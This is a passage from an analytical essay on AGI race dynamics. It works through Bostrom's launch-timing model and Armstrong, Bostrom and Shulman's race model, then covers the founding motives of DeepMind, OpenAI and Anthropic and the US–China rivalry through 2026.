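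Average life expectancy is a poor guide to what people would accept. By that measure, a launch certain to kill 96% of people would count as an improvement if it gave the rest 1,400 years of life. Bostrom himself notes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once, and some of his later models include this risk aversion.

He then asks how long to wait if safety research reduces the danger over time. Let p be the risk of extinction from launching today, r the continuous rate at which that risk falls, m_0 the annual death rate before launch and m_1 the death rate afterwards. The best waiting time is

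t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m_0 + r) / (m_0 − m_1)]

and if this is negative, the best time is now. With m_0 = 1/40 and m_1 = 1/1,400, the formula gives these waiting times:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
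| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The percentages in the headings are shares of the remaining risk. Waits are short when research is very fast, because the work is soon done. They are often short when research is very slow, too, because waiting achieves little. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch in the model is when the risk has fallen to about 19%.

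Bostrom's simplifying assumption of a constant death rate, one in 40 a year, exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. It implies 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the number implied by his own figure of 170,000 a day. Most people who have 40 years left are in little danger of dying next year. With an annual death rate of 0.75%, the eight-month wait in the table becomes about 11 years. The true wait is somewhat shorter, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but still far longer than eight months.

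In a more elaborate model, Bostrom distinguishes between the time before anyone can build AGI and a pause before its full deployment. He assumes that safety research will speed up sharply once researchers have the system to study. Under that assumption, the best plan, which he describes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is often to develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before fully deploying it.

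Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to take precautions, but he observes that the leader was only a few months ahead in 2026. If developers all rush towards AGI hoping to pause later, they may arrive too close together for any of them to pause alone.

Bostrom says that his analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not by itself support any particular policy. When he introduced the paper online, he explained that he had planned to analyse existential risk as well but had left that for future work. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, he added that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is the correct one, only that it might be part of a better view. One reader still expected people to cite the paper as a general case for acceleration. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads it as such a case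 and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom, who is 58, is one of the people whose interests the paper tries to calculate, and he worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

### A model of a race

None of these calculations includes a competitor who reacts. The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest model that does. In it, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for a national race as a prisoner's dilemma, then give their objections to it.

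The prisoner's dilemma allows only two choices, racing or not racing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each team decide how much safety to give up. Their model works as follows:

- Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than risk-taking.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
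- The team with the highest c − s builds AI first. It succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team then chooses the safety level that is best for itself, given what the others choose. In the first case, there are two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, and neither team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his colleagues thought this ignorance was close to the real situation in 2013, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build.

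If a team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ, or 0.005 when μ is 2. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth nothing, so the higher chance of winning adds 0.005 × s to its expected payoff. But the team adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. At full safety, s is 1 and the gain equals the loss, so neither team has a reason to lower its safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

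Now suppose one team has a capability of 1.2 and the other 0.9, and each knows only its own. In equilibrium, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. The stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.6, so the risk is 40%. Weaker teams take more risks because they rarely win, and a team's own recklessness hurts it only when it wins.

If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger one chooses a safety level of only 0.3, the size of its lead. If it chose a higher level, the weaker team could win by dropping its own precautions, and would do so because it considers the stronger team's success as bad as a disaster (e = 1). The risk of disaster is now 70%. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e were 0.5, the leader could raise its safety level to 0.6, because the weaker team would have to cut its own to 0.3 to win, and would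 gain nothing by doing so.

These percentages are for one pair of capabilities. The next table gives the average risk over all possible capabilities when μ = 2.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
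| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

### Why more teams and more information can be dangerous

With five teams that know nothing, each has only a one-in-five chance of winning. Lowering safety by 0.01 still raises that chance by 0.005, but the expected loss from doing so falls from 0.005 to 0.002 because the team is less likely to be the one that causes the disaster. The five teams stop lowering safety only when it reaches 0.4.

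Having more teams can also increase the danger that one of them mistakes an unsafe system for a safe one. Rendall and colleagues mention the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several groups judge independently whether something is safe and the least cautious one decides for everyone. If five teams each have an independent 10% chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one of them makes it is 41%.

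Information is dangerous in the model because teams with it can tell when a contest is close. A team that doesn't know where it stands has to choose one level of safety for every contest, close or uneven. Once it knows, it takes more risks in the close contests, and it can't make up for this in the uneven ones by raising its safety above the maximum of 1.

Armstrong and his colleagues found exceptions to both results. When capability matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everything can be safer than teams that know only their own capability. For two teams with e and μ both at 0.5, the risks are 67% and 78% respectively. Extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because a reckless weak team then seldom wins. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is about 3% with two teams and 1% with five.

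The result about information is compatible with Belfield's advice to find out whether a rival is really racing, because every team in the model is known to exist and to be competing. The teams may be uncertain only about how capable they are. Discovering that a supposed rival has no programme, as the Alsos mission did in Strasbourg, reduces the number of teams. Discovering that the rival is far behind, as American analysts did in 1961, shows the leader that it can be careful and still win. The increase in danger is an average over all possible discoveries, and comes from the cases where the contest turns out to be close.

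The three authors suggest that teams might sometimes do better to keep their progress secret, though they concede that secrecy makes trust harder to build. Merging teams is a more promising remedy because it reduces their number, and so is anything that reduces enmity. When enmity (e) is zero, no team minds who wins, so every team chooses full safety.

A team may set its enmity, e, at 1 without hating its rival. It may expect the rival to rule as a tyrant, or it may expect to make no money if the rival wins. It will cut the same corners in either case, so the model can't show whether real builders hurry out of fear or for profit. The model does show that longtermism isn't needed to explain corner-cutting, since the teams don't have to care about future generations.

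What a team fears also matters. A team that worries only that a rival is careless has no reason to mind if the rival succeeds safely, so its e is zero. It would have no reason to cut corners to beat a careful competitor.

### Later models

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the version of the model in which everyone knows everything. Under a windfall clause, companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI, so they lose less if another company wins. If the promise cut enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5, the risk for two teams would fall from 42% to 23%. The clause can reduce only the enmity that comes from money, so it would do little to reassure someone who feared how a rival would use its power.

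Armstrong and his colleagues model a race decided by a single victory. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) divides the race into many rounds, and companies also sell the products they develop along the way. Two companies share each round's market in proportion to their speed. A company that ignores safety may be found out, and then nobody buys its product.

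Suppose that ignoring safety doubles a company's speed. Against a safe competitor, it takes two-thirds of the market instead of half. A 25% chance of exposure brings its expected share back down to half, so in that round it gains only what it saves on precautions. But the prize for finishing first remains, and it matters more when fewer rounds of sales are left. Customers and inspectors are therefore likely to restrain companies less as AGI comes closer. This is one way that believing AGI is near could lead companies to cut corners, even if they thought no worse of their rivals.

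*To regulate or not* also divides the race into rounds, and assumes that only the developer who ignores safety suffers when something goes wrong. A disaster that struck everyone would weaken the incentive to be careful, because a developer facing a reckless competitor could take every precaution and still be destroyed. Like the other models, this one assumes that developers respond consistently to incentives. Experiments with human players, such as those of Fernández Domingos and Han, only partly support that assumption.

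### A careful newcomer

All of these models assume a fixed set of competitors, but someone who uses a race-to-build rationale is usually deciding whether to join. The 2013 model can be adapted to that decision. In it, the two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2 choose full safety when they know nothing about anyone's capability. If a third team of the same kind joins, all three reduce their safety to two-thirds, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 33%.

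Suppose instead that the newcomer always takes full precautions. The two original teams now each have a smaller chance of winning, so they have less to lose by being reckless. They reduce their safety to about 0.77, and the risk of disaster rises to about 18%, even though the newcomer could never cause one.

When μ is 1, skill counts for less, and the two original teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which already creates a 50% risk before the newcomer arrives. A newcomer that takes full precautions then barely changes the risk. It wins less than 4% of the time because the others take risks to stay ahead, and their slightly greater haste cancels out the safety it adds when it wins.

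In this model, the newcomer can't improve its competitors by inventing cheaper safety methods for them to copy, persuading a government to regulate them or reducing the enmity between them. Amodei's argument that a careful company leads others to adopt safer practices relies on such effects. Without them, a careful founder would need to be much more capable than the existing teams to make the race safer by joining it.

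## Why DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were founded, 2010–2021

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who believed AGI could cause a catastrophe. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic were careful newcomers to a race that other teams had already begun. DeepMind's founders started in 2010, when few people were trying to build AGI, and their argument for building it did not depend on the threat of a worse rival building it first.

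### DeepMind and the risk of extinction

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, expected AGI long before most researchers took the idea seriously. According to TIME, he was still a software engineer when he first estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and in 2003 he began a doctorate to study the subject. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes a London talk that Legg ended with a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. Legg met Demis Hassabis at University College London in 2009, and in 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. They aimed to develop AGI and use it to solve humanity's problems.

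In a 2011 interview, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* repeated his remark that "human extinction will probably occur". Legg had gone on to say that extinction within a year of human-level AI was very different from extinction within a million years. He put the chance of extinction within a year at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and thought nobody had a good estimate.

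Legg also had a safety argument for working on AGI that did not depend on beating a rival. He said researchers could hardly make AGI safe without understanding how it would work. The argument has a gap, because people can study possible designs without trying to build one. Legg foresaw an arms race, which might start if companies or governments began to "secretly panic", but he named no rival he wanted to beat.

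DeepMind's founders justified starting the company by their belief that AGI was near and their hope that it would bring great benefits. When they sold the company for about $500 million, Google agreed as part of the terms to create a safety and ethics review board. Co-founder Shane Legg also routinely discussed the risks of AGI with job applicants to see how they reacted. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, told TIME that these conversations made her worry about her children's future.

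### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Altman's May 2015 email to Musk argued that the development of AI was inevitable but did not explain why Google would be a worse developer. Later emails in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show that the reason was fear that one company or one man would control AGI.

In June 2015 Altman proposed creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", because a future with widely distributed power seemed the safest. Despite this aim, he suggested that a board of five people (himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz) decide how to use the technology whenever its best use for the world was not obvious.

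Musk was the most frightened of DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if it won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's goal included avoiding "an AGI dictatorship", and that they shared Musk's concern that Hassabis could create one.

OpenAI's founders had good evidence that Google was ahead. Sutskever estimated in July 2017 that one Google laboratory had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, while OpenAI had 600. The founders gave no comparable evidence that Hassabis wanted to rule over others. Readers of the email collection asked why the founders had singled him out, and the best answer anyone offered was that he excels at Diplomacy, a board game that rewards betrayal.

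Musk also held that, in uncertain cases, it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". He thought DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though perhaps not 50%. With the illustrative figures used earlier, the sprint formula gave a threshold of 44%, so a builder should sprint at 50% but not at 10%. Musk's rule would be sound if overestimating a rival did no harm, but a builder who does so may start an unnecessary race.

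Sutskever replied that nobody could yet build AI because the field lacked key ideas. By July 2017 he was more confident. He wrote in an email that computers might be powerful enough for AGI within as little as four years, and that finding the right algorithm would take two to four years more. He believed this sincerely enough to base a hiring and hardware plan on it. In the same email he predicted that within three years researchers would completely solve robotics and AI would consistently win programming competitions. Neither had happened by July 2020.

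OpenAI's founders soon feared one another as well. Brockman reported that Musk seemed set on owning 50–60% of a planned for-profit company, and Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly. Sutskever and Brockman told him it made no sense to guard against a dictatorship by Hassabis by creating a structure that would let Musk become a dictator. They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Musk broke off the negotiations within ten minutes and left the board in February 2018.

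### What the trial added

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that it had betrayed its non-profit mission by becoming a for-profit company. OpenAI responded by publishing emails from November 2015 in which Musk said that an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would probably be better. At the trial in 2026, Altman testified that Musk was the one who had wanted to take control (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*).

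On 18 May, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury was advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises, so the verdict cannot show whose account of the founding is true.

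The exhibits are more useful, and PC Gamer noted that Hassabis is one of their main themes. OpenAI had earlier published a December 2018 email in which Musk lamented that humanity's future was in the hands of someone whose name OpenAI had removed. Trial coverage copied by Digitpatrox gives the name as "Demis". In the same email, Musk put OpenAI's chance of mattering beside Google at 0% unless it changed dramatically. A few weeks earlier, he had written that he hoped to use Tesla's money to "keep Google honest". He still feared Google but had lost faith in OpenAI, and he had moved his plan to Tesla.

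Private emails are better evidence of motive than a launch announcement, but these emails are also biased. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were writing to their main donor, who they knew dreaded DeepMind, so they had reason to agree with him.

### The promise to stop competing

In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI should put more effort into safety, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He wanted the company to express a "better red than dead" outlook, a reference to the Cold War slogan meaning that communist rule was preferable to nuclear war. Compton had similarly thought Nazi slavery better than a risk of ending humanity.

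OpenAI turned this outlook into a promise in its Charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018. In the draft that Altman sent Musk, OpenAI said it was concerned that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. It promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In a March 2019 draft announcement of its new for-profit arm, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with such a project even if its investors received nothing.

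A builder who feared a bad outcome, and did not mainly want the prize, would make this promise. In the race model by Armstrong and his colleagues, a team that kept it would lower the risk both by having no enmity towards a careful rival and by in effect merging with that rival into a single team.

But the clause left OpenAI to judge whether a rival shared its values, and the founders had trouble trusting even each other. It also gave no rule for cases where several companies were close to AGI at once. If OpenAI helped one of them, the others might race harder. The same Charter said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge because advocacy alone would not be enough, so the company had to keep racing until the clause required it to stop.

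OpenAI has not announced that a rival met the condition for stepping aside, nor has it formally withdrawn the promise. When it restructured in October 2025, its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) required the new company to publish the Charter. The five principles that Altman (2026) set out in *Our principles* do not mention stepping aside. He wrote only that OpenAI expects to need periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

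OpenAI's new principles do not repeal the Charter, so the documents do not quite establish Euronews's (2026) conclusion that OpenAI "will no longer step aside". Still, a duty to publish a promise is much weaker than a duty to keep it, and OpenAI's other statements have moved in the same direction. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the mission statement no longer includes the word "safely". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, praises commercial competition for driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power, whereas the Charter had treated competition close to AGI as a danger.

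### Anthropic and the race to the top

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic the following year. They left over safety, but also over power and credit, according to Hagey's *Wall Street Journal* article *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI*, reprinted by To Vima. Hagey also writes that Amodei has recently likened OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product. Anthropic staff call their brand the "healthy alternative". These remarks describe a later commercial rivalry and are weak evidence of what the founders thought in 2020.

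Amodei gave his own account in November 2026. He had trained as a biologist and joined the field in 2014 because he expected AI to speed up the search for treatments. By 2016 he was working on AI's risks and wondering whether to be in the field at all. He decided that the danger depended on how people built the technology, rather than being a fixed probability, and that a careful company could therefore reduce the risk from everyone's models.

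Amodei calls the method a "Race to the Top". Competitors can copy the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its analyses of risk can help the public oversee the industry. Competition for staff also puts pressure on other companies. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

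Amodei denies that the Race to the Top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". If so, Anthropic's founding case is not a pure race-to-build rationale. It assumes that many others can build powerful AI, but Anthropic doesn't have to beat them. It only has to be more careful and get them to follow its example. The case depends most on the premise that the founders are more careful than other developers.

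Some of Anthropic's statements are harder to reconcile with the denial. Amodei also insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which means that someone else must. In 2023 Anthropic told prospective investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Start-ups often exaggerate to investors, but the pitch still described AI development as a race that could be won.

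Anthropic's 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety* gives another reason for the company's existence, arguing that researchers need the most capable models to study their dangers. This resembles Legg's argument that people have to understand AGI before they can make it safe. In *Anthropic*, Matuschak objected that the statement did not discuss incentives, although the founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to accelerate. Matuschak also asked why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. Amodei's story about recruits responds to the question about other laboratories. On incentives, he says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

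By early 2021 some of OpenAI's senior researchers had left to set an example for it, but OpenAI had once had a similar plan itself. In his January 2018 email, Brockman wanted it to keep "the other actors honest and open via leading by example".

OpenAI's founders named DeepMind as the danger, and Anthropic's founders defined their company against OpenAI. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) says that for a decade the fear inside these companies was attached to particular people, "Demis, Elon, Sam". But the fears differed. Musk thought Hassabis might use AGI to rule, which better safety methods at Google would not have prevented. Anthropic's main complaint about OpenAI was that it was careless. The Race to the Top makes sense only as a response to carelessness, because a careless company can learn from a careful one.

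### Longtermist money and the founders' ethics

People worried about existential risk helped to pay for all three companies, though not to the same extent.

| Date | Funder | Company | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2014 | Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype | DeepMind | Early investment |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | OpenAI | $30 million over three years, with a board seat for its head, Holden Karnofsky |
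| May 2021 | Tallinn (lead investor), Moskovitz and others | Anthropic | $124 million |
| April 2022 | Sam Bankman-Fried (lead investor) and others | Anthropic | $580 million |

Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011) reports that Tallinn told a conference in Copenhagen he had no doubt that people would create an AI in the near future, and was concerned that superior AIs would wipe out humans. Anyone who thinks this could happen in their own lifetime can worry about it without being a longtermist.

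Open Philanthropy had closer ties to longtermism, and later listed its AI work under that heading. Its money arrived more than a year after OpenAI's launch and was small compared with the $1 billion that Microsoft invested in 2019. It may also have discouraged OpenAI from commercializing quickly. In September 2017 Altman told Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk and OpenAI, that the plan for a for-profit company had irked Karnofsky. Altman said Karnofsky might give more if OpenAI remained a non-profit, and mentioned $100 million. But Karnofsky had made no firm commitment, and this account comes from Altman through Zilis.

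Anthropic depended much more on such donors. Bankman-Fried was a prominent supporter of longtermist causes until his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. Tallinn has said that Anthropic could have raised as much money without him, and that he thinks its founders did not want venture capitalists' desire for profit to influence their early strategy much. He has also acknowledged that it is hard to know whether funding such companies does more good than harm.

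The founders' ethics varied. Musk showed the clearest sympathy with longtermism. In 2022 he called William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, a defence of longtermism, "a close match for my philosophy". But he said this seven years after he helped to found OpenAI, and his emails from the early years are about dictatorship and losing to Google, not future generations. In his emails, Altman stressed individual empowerment and the fair distribution of benefits.

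At DeepMind, Legg feared extinction but also expected AGI in his lifetime. Hassabis wanted to use it to solve scientific and social problems, and TIME describes Suleyman as a progressive activist. Amodei hoped AI would help cure diseases, including some that had affected him and his family, which is a reason to want it soon for the sake of people alive today. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, is married to Karnofsky, but she said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism". Effective altruism is a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible. Longtermism became influential within it, and Anthropic drew many early staff from it.

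### Whether the newcomers made the field safer or faster

Competition for researchers began on the day OpenAI was announced. Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff "massive counteroffers", and the next day OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000. OpenAI's published research also helped DeepMind. In July 2017 Sutskever reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated bodies to run and jump. Six months later Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, warned Musk that if OpenAI could not seriously compete, publishing its work might make things worse by helping Google "for free".

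The best evidence against Anthropic comes from late 2022. Anthropic had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, that spring, but chose to use it for safety research before releasing it to the public. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* cites four people who said that Altman told employees to rush out a competing product as soon as OpenAI heard about the chatbot. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later.

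Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude was the kind of restraint the Race to the Top calls for, but news of Claude still led OpenAI to hurry. Similarly, in the adapted race model, a newcomer that takes every precaution can make the other teams more reckless. The size of the effect on OpenAI is uncertain because it already had the underlying technology and might have released something similar within months, but ChatGPT's success then drew far more money and competitors into the field. In *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) blames the split between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race-like dynamic towards more powerful models.

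In its Charter, OpenAI had promised to help a "value-aligned" project that would probably build AGI within two years. Anthropic, founded by safety-minded former colleagues, was a plausible candidate for such a project. A chatbot in 2022 was nowhere near AGI, so OpenAI broke no promise, but it did not respond with relief to having a careful competitor.

Defenders of the newcomers argue that these companies changed how the whole industry behaves. Amodei's account of recruits is plausible, and other developers published safety frameworks after Anthropic issued one in 2023, though competition later put those commitments under strain. His mechanism works best for practices that recruits or customers can see and that competitors can adopt with little sacrifice. It works less well for slowing down, which requires a large sacrifice, and many talented recruits want to work wherever progress is fastest.

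A new developer makes the world safer only if the practices others copy from it reduce risk by more than its work increases risk by hastening AGI. Suppose a company brings AGI forward by a year, and another year of safety research would have cut the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points. The copied practices would have to cut the risk by more than two points. Nobody has measured either effect for OpenAI or Anthropic, and the people with the best information work for the companies.

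## China as the named rival, 2022–2026

OpenAI's founders worried about Google, and Anthropic's worried about careless American companies. Neither group's reasons for starting a company depended on China. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers, and over the next four years American officials and AI executives increasingly named China as the reason to stay ahead.

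In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman still thought that the dominant view in American politics favoured only a general technological lead over China, not a race to superintelligence. The argument for a race came mostly from people who worked in AI.

### From a forecast to a slogan

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on controlling superintelligence at OpenAI, published a book-length series of essays called *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024. In one of them, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could decide a war. His example was the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed Iraq's army, the fourth-largest in the world, in a hundred-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligent machines could do decades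 of military research in a few years, so a short lead in AI would become a lead of that size in weapons. He thought such a lead might even let a country find and destroy an opponent's nuclear forces.

Aschenbrenner rated Chinese models as at best equal to those of second-tier American companies, and wrote about an all-out Chinese effort as something that would come "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI". He expected China would then steal American algorithms and build bigger data centres, having added about as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States had in total. Like Szilard's fear in 1939, this was a forecast about a government that had not yet acted. Lawfare noted that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis, so he had a financial interest in the boom he predicted.

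In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, had "Winning the Race" on its cover. The essay *Please don’t win the AI race* quotes Trump as saying that "America is the country that started the AI race" and would win it.

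The administration's chip policy did not match its slogan. National security experts were angry when the government let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chips to China (Phenomenal World 2025), and by January 2026 Trump was also easing the ban on the more powerful H200. A government that expected the winner to dominate the world would be unlikely to sell its rival chips that could help it win, and Rendall and colleagues take these sales as a sign that the United States has not consistently tried to race. Companies also cited the race in ordinary lobbying. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, OpenAI argued that rules on copyrighted material would damage America's chances against China.

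Amodei has been more consistent. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched some of the best American ones at low cost. Amodei responded in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, he wrote, both countries would have such AI, and China might put more of its talent and money into military uses. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have it for a time, and they might turn that lead into a lasting one.

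In 2026 Amodei told Bloomberg that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing American Marines of the Second World War. He proposed that democracies share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries, while drawing in as many other countries as possible.

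### What China is trying to build

The Alsos mission could look for one government programme, but private companies build China's leading models, so the companies' aims have to be considered separately from the state's.

Some of these companies do want AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that AGI was the company's goal, and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Amodei says DeepSeek's staff seem like "smart, curious researchers who just want to make useful technology", and he doesn't regard them as adversaries, but he worries about the government they answer to. Chhabra, who works on national security at Anthropic, says in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that Chinese technology companies stopped resisting the security services after Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view. If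 he is right, the researchers' peaceful intentions offer little protection, because the state can use whatever they build.

There is much less evidence that the Chinese state is funding a sprint to AGI. Its 2017 national plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and its later AI+ initiative is about using AI in the economy and government. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the company's fullest case for treating China as a rival, reports that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and computer chips. But the large chip programmes began years before the American export controls, and a wish for self-sufficiency explains spending on chips at least as well as a sprint to AGI does.

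Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding in 2025 that neither Chinese public statements nor the available evidence on investment supported the idea that China was racing to AGI. In a later passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was constructed and promoted almost entirely by "US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have privileged information and profit from the policies they recommend. The US Air Force was in a similar position during the missile gap.

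In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave three more reasons to think that no race to AGI was under way. Governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between companies and countries, and many leading models were open-weight, so anyone could download and run them. The last reason has since weakened. By May 2026, according to Anthropic, Chinese companies seemed to be withholding the weights of their best models, though they may just have wanted to make money from them.

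Most of this evidence is public, and a government can conceal its intentions more easily than it can conceal construction. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need data centres large enough for other countries to observe from outside, much as a German bomb would have needed huge factories. But the absence of such construction is less reassuring than the absence of German factories was in 1944, because China could start late and steal a finished model. It would then avoid most of the development cost, though it would still need many chips to run the model.

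### Chips and models

China is far behind in computing power but close behind in model quality. The first two estimates in the table are Amodei's, the next two are Anthropic's, and the last is from the research group Epoch AI, which compared Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

| Date | Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek's reported stock of Nvidia chips | 50,000, perhaps a half to a third of what a major American company had |
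| January 2025 | Age of the American models that DeepSeek's V3 nearly matched | 7–10 months |
| May 2026 | Computing power of the chips Huawei would make in 2026, compared with Nvidia's | 4%, falling to 2% in 2027 |
| May 2026 | Lag of the best Chinese models | At least several months |
| November 2026 | Capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, compared with the world's largest | About 7% |

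The 4% figure understates China's computing power because it leaves out foreign chips. Federal prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models in South-East Asia, on American chips that they could not legally import. Anthropic cites a study which found that closing such loopholes would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

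Aschenbrenner thought China had a reasonable chance of making good AI chips in large numbers within a few years. He expected electricity, which China has in abundance, to limit the largest projects more than chips would. By late 2026, chips were still China's main constraint. Chhabra, speaking for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025).

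Despite this shortage, the best Chinese models were only months behind in December 2026. Anthropic attributes this to talented researchers, foreign chips and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. It accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those outputs. Anthropic thinks the American lead could grow to between 12 and 24 months by 2028 if the government stopped the copying and the chip smuggling.

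Anthropic has a commercial interest in this account because it sells the models it wants to protect from copying. The ChinAI newsletter article *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's policy papers to religious doctrine and accuses it of ignoring contradictory evidence. Anthropic's low estimate of Huawei's output weakens the case for alarm, but it also supports the company's claim that export controls work.

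If Chinese companies keep up by copying American models, an American slowdown would slow them down too. That lowers q, the chance in the sprint formula that a rival builds the technology anyway. It doesn't lower q to zero, because China would still have its researchers and what they had already learned. American companies would have to slow down together, since Chinese companies could copy any that didn't.

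### Why a Chinese lead would matter

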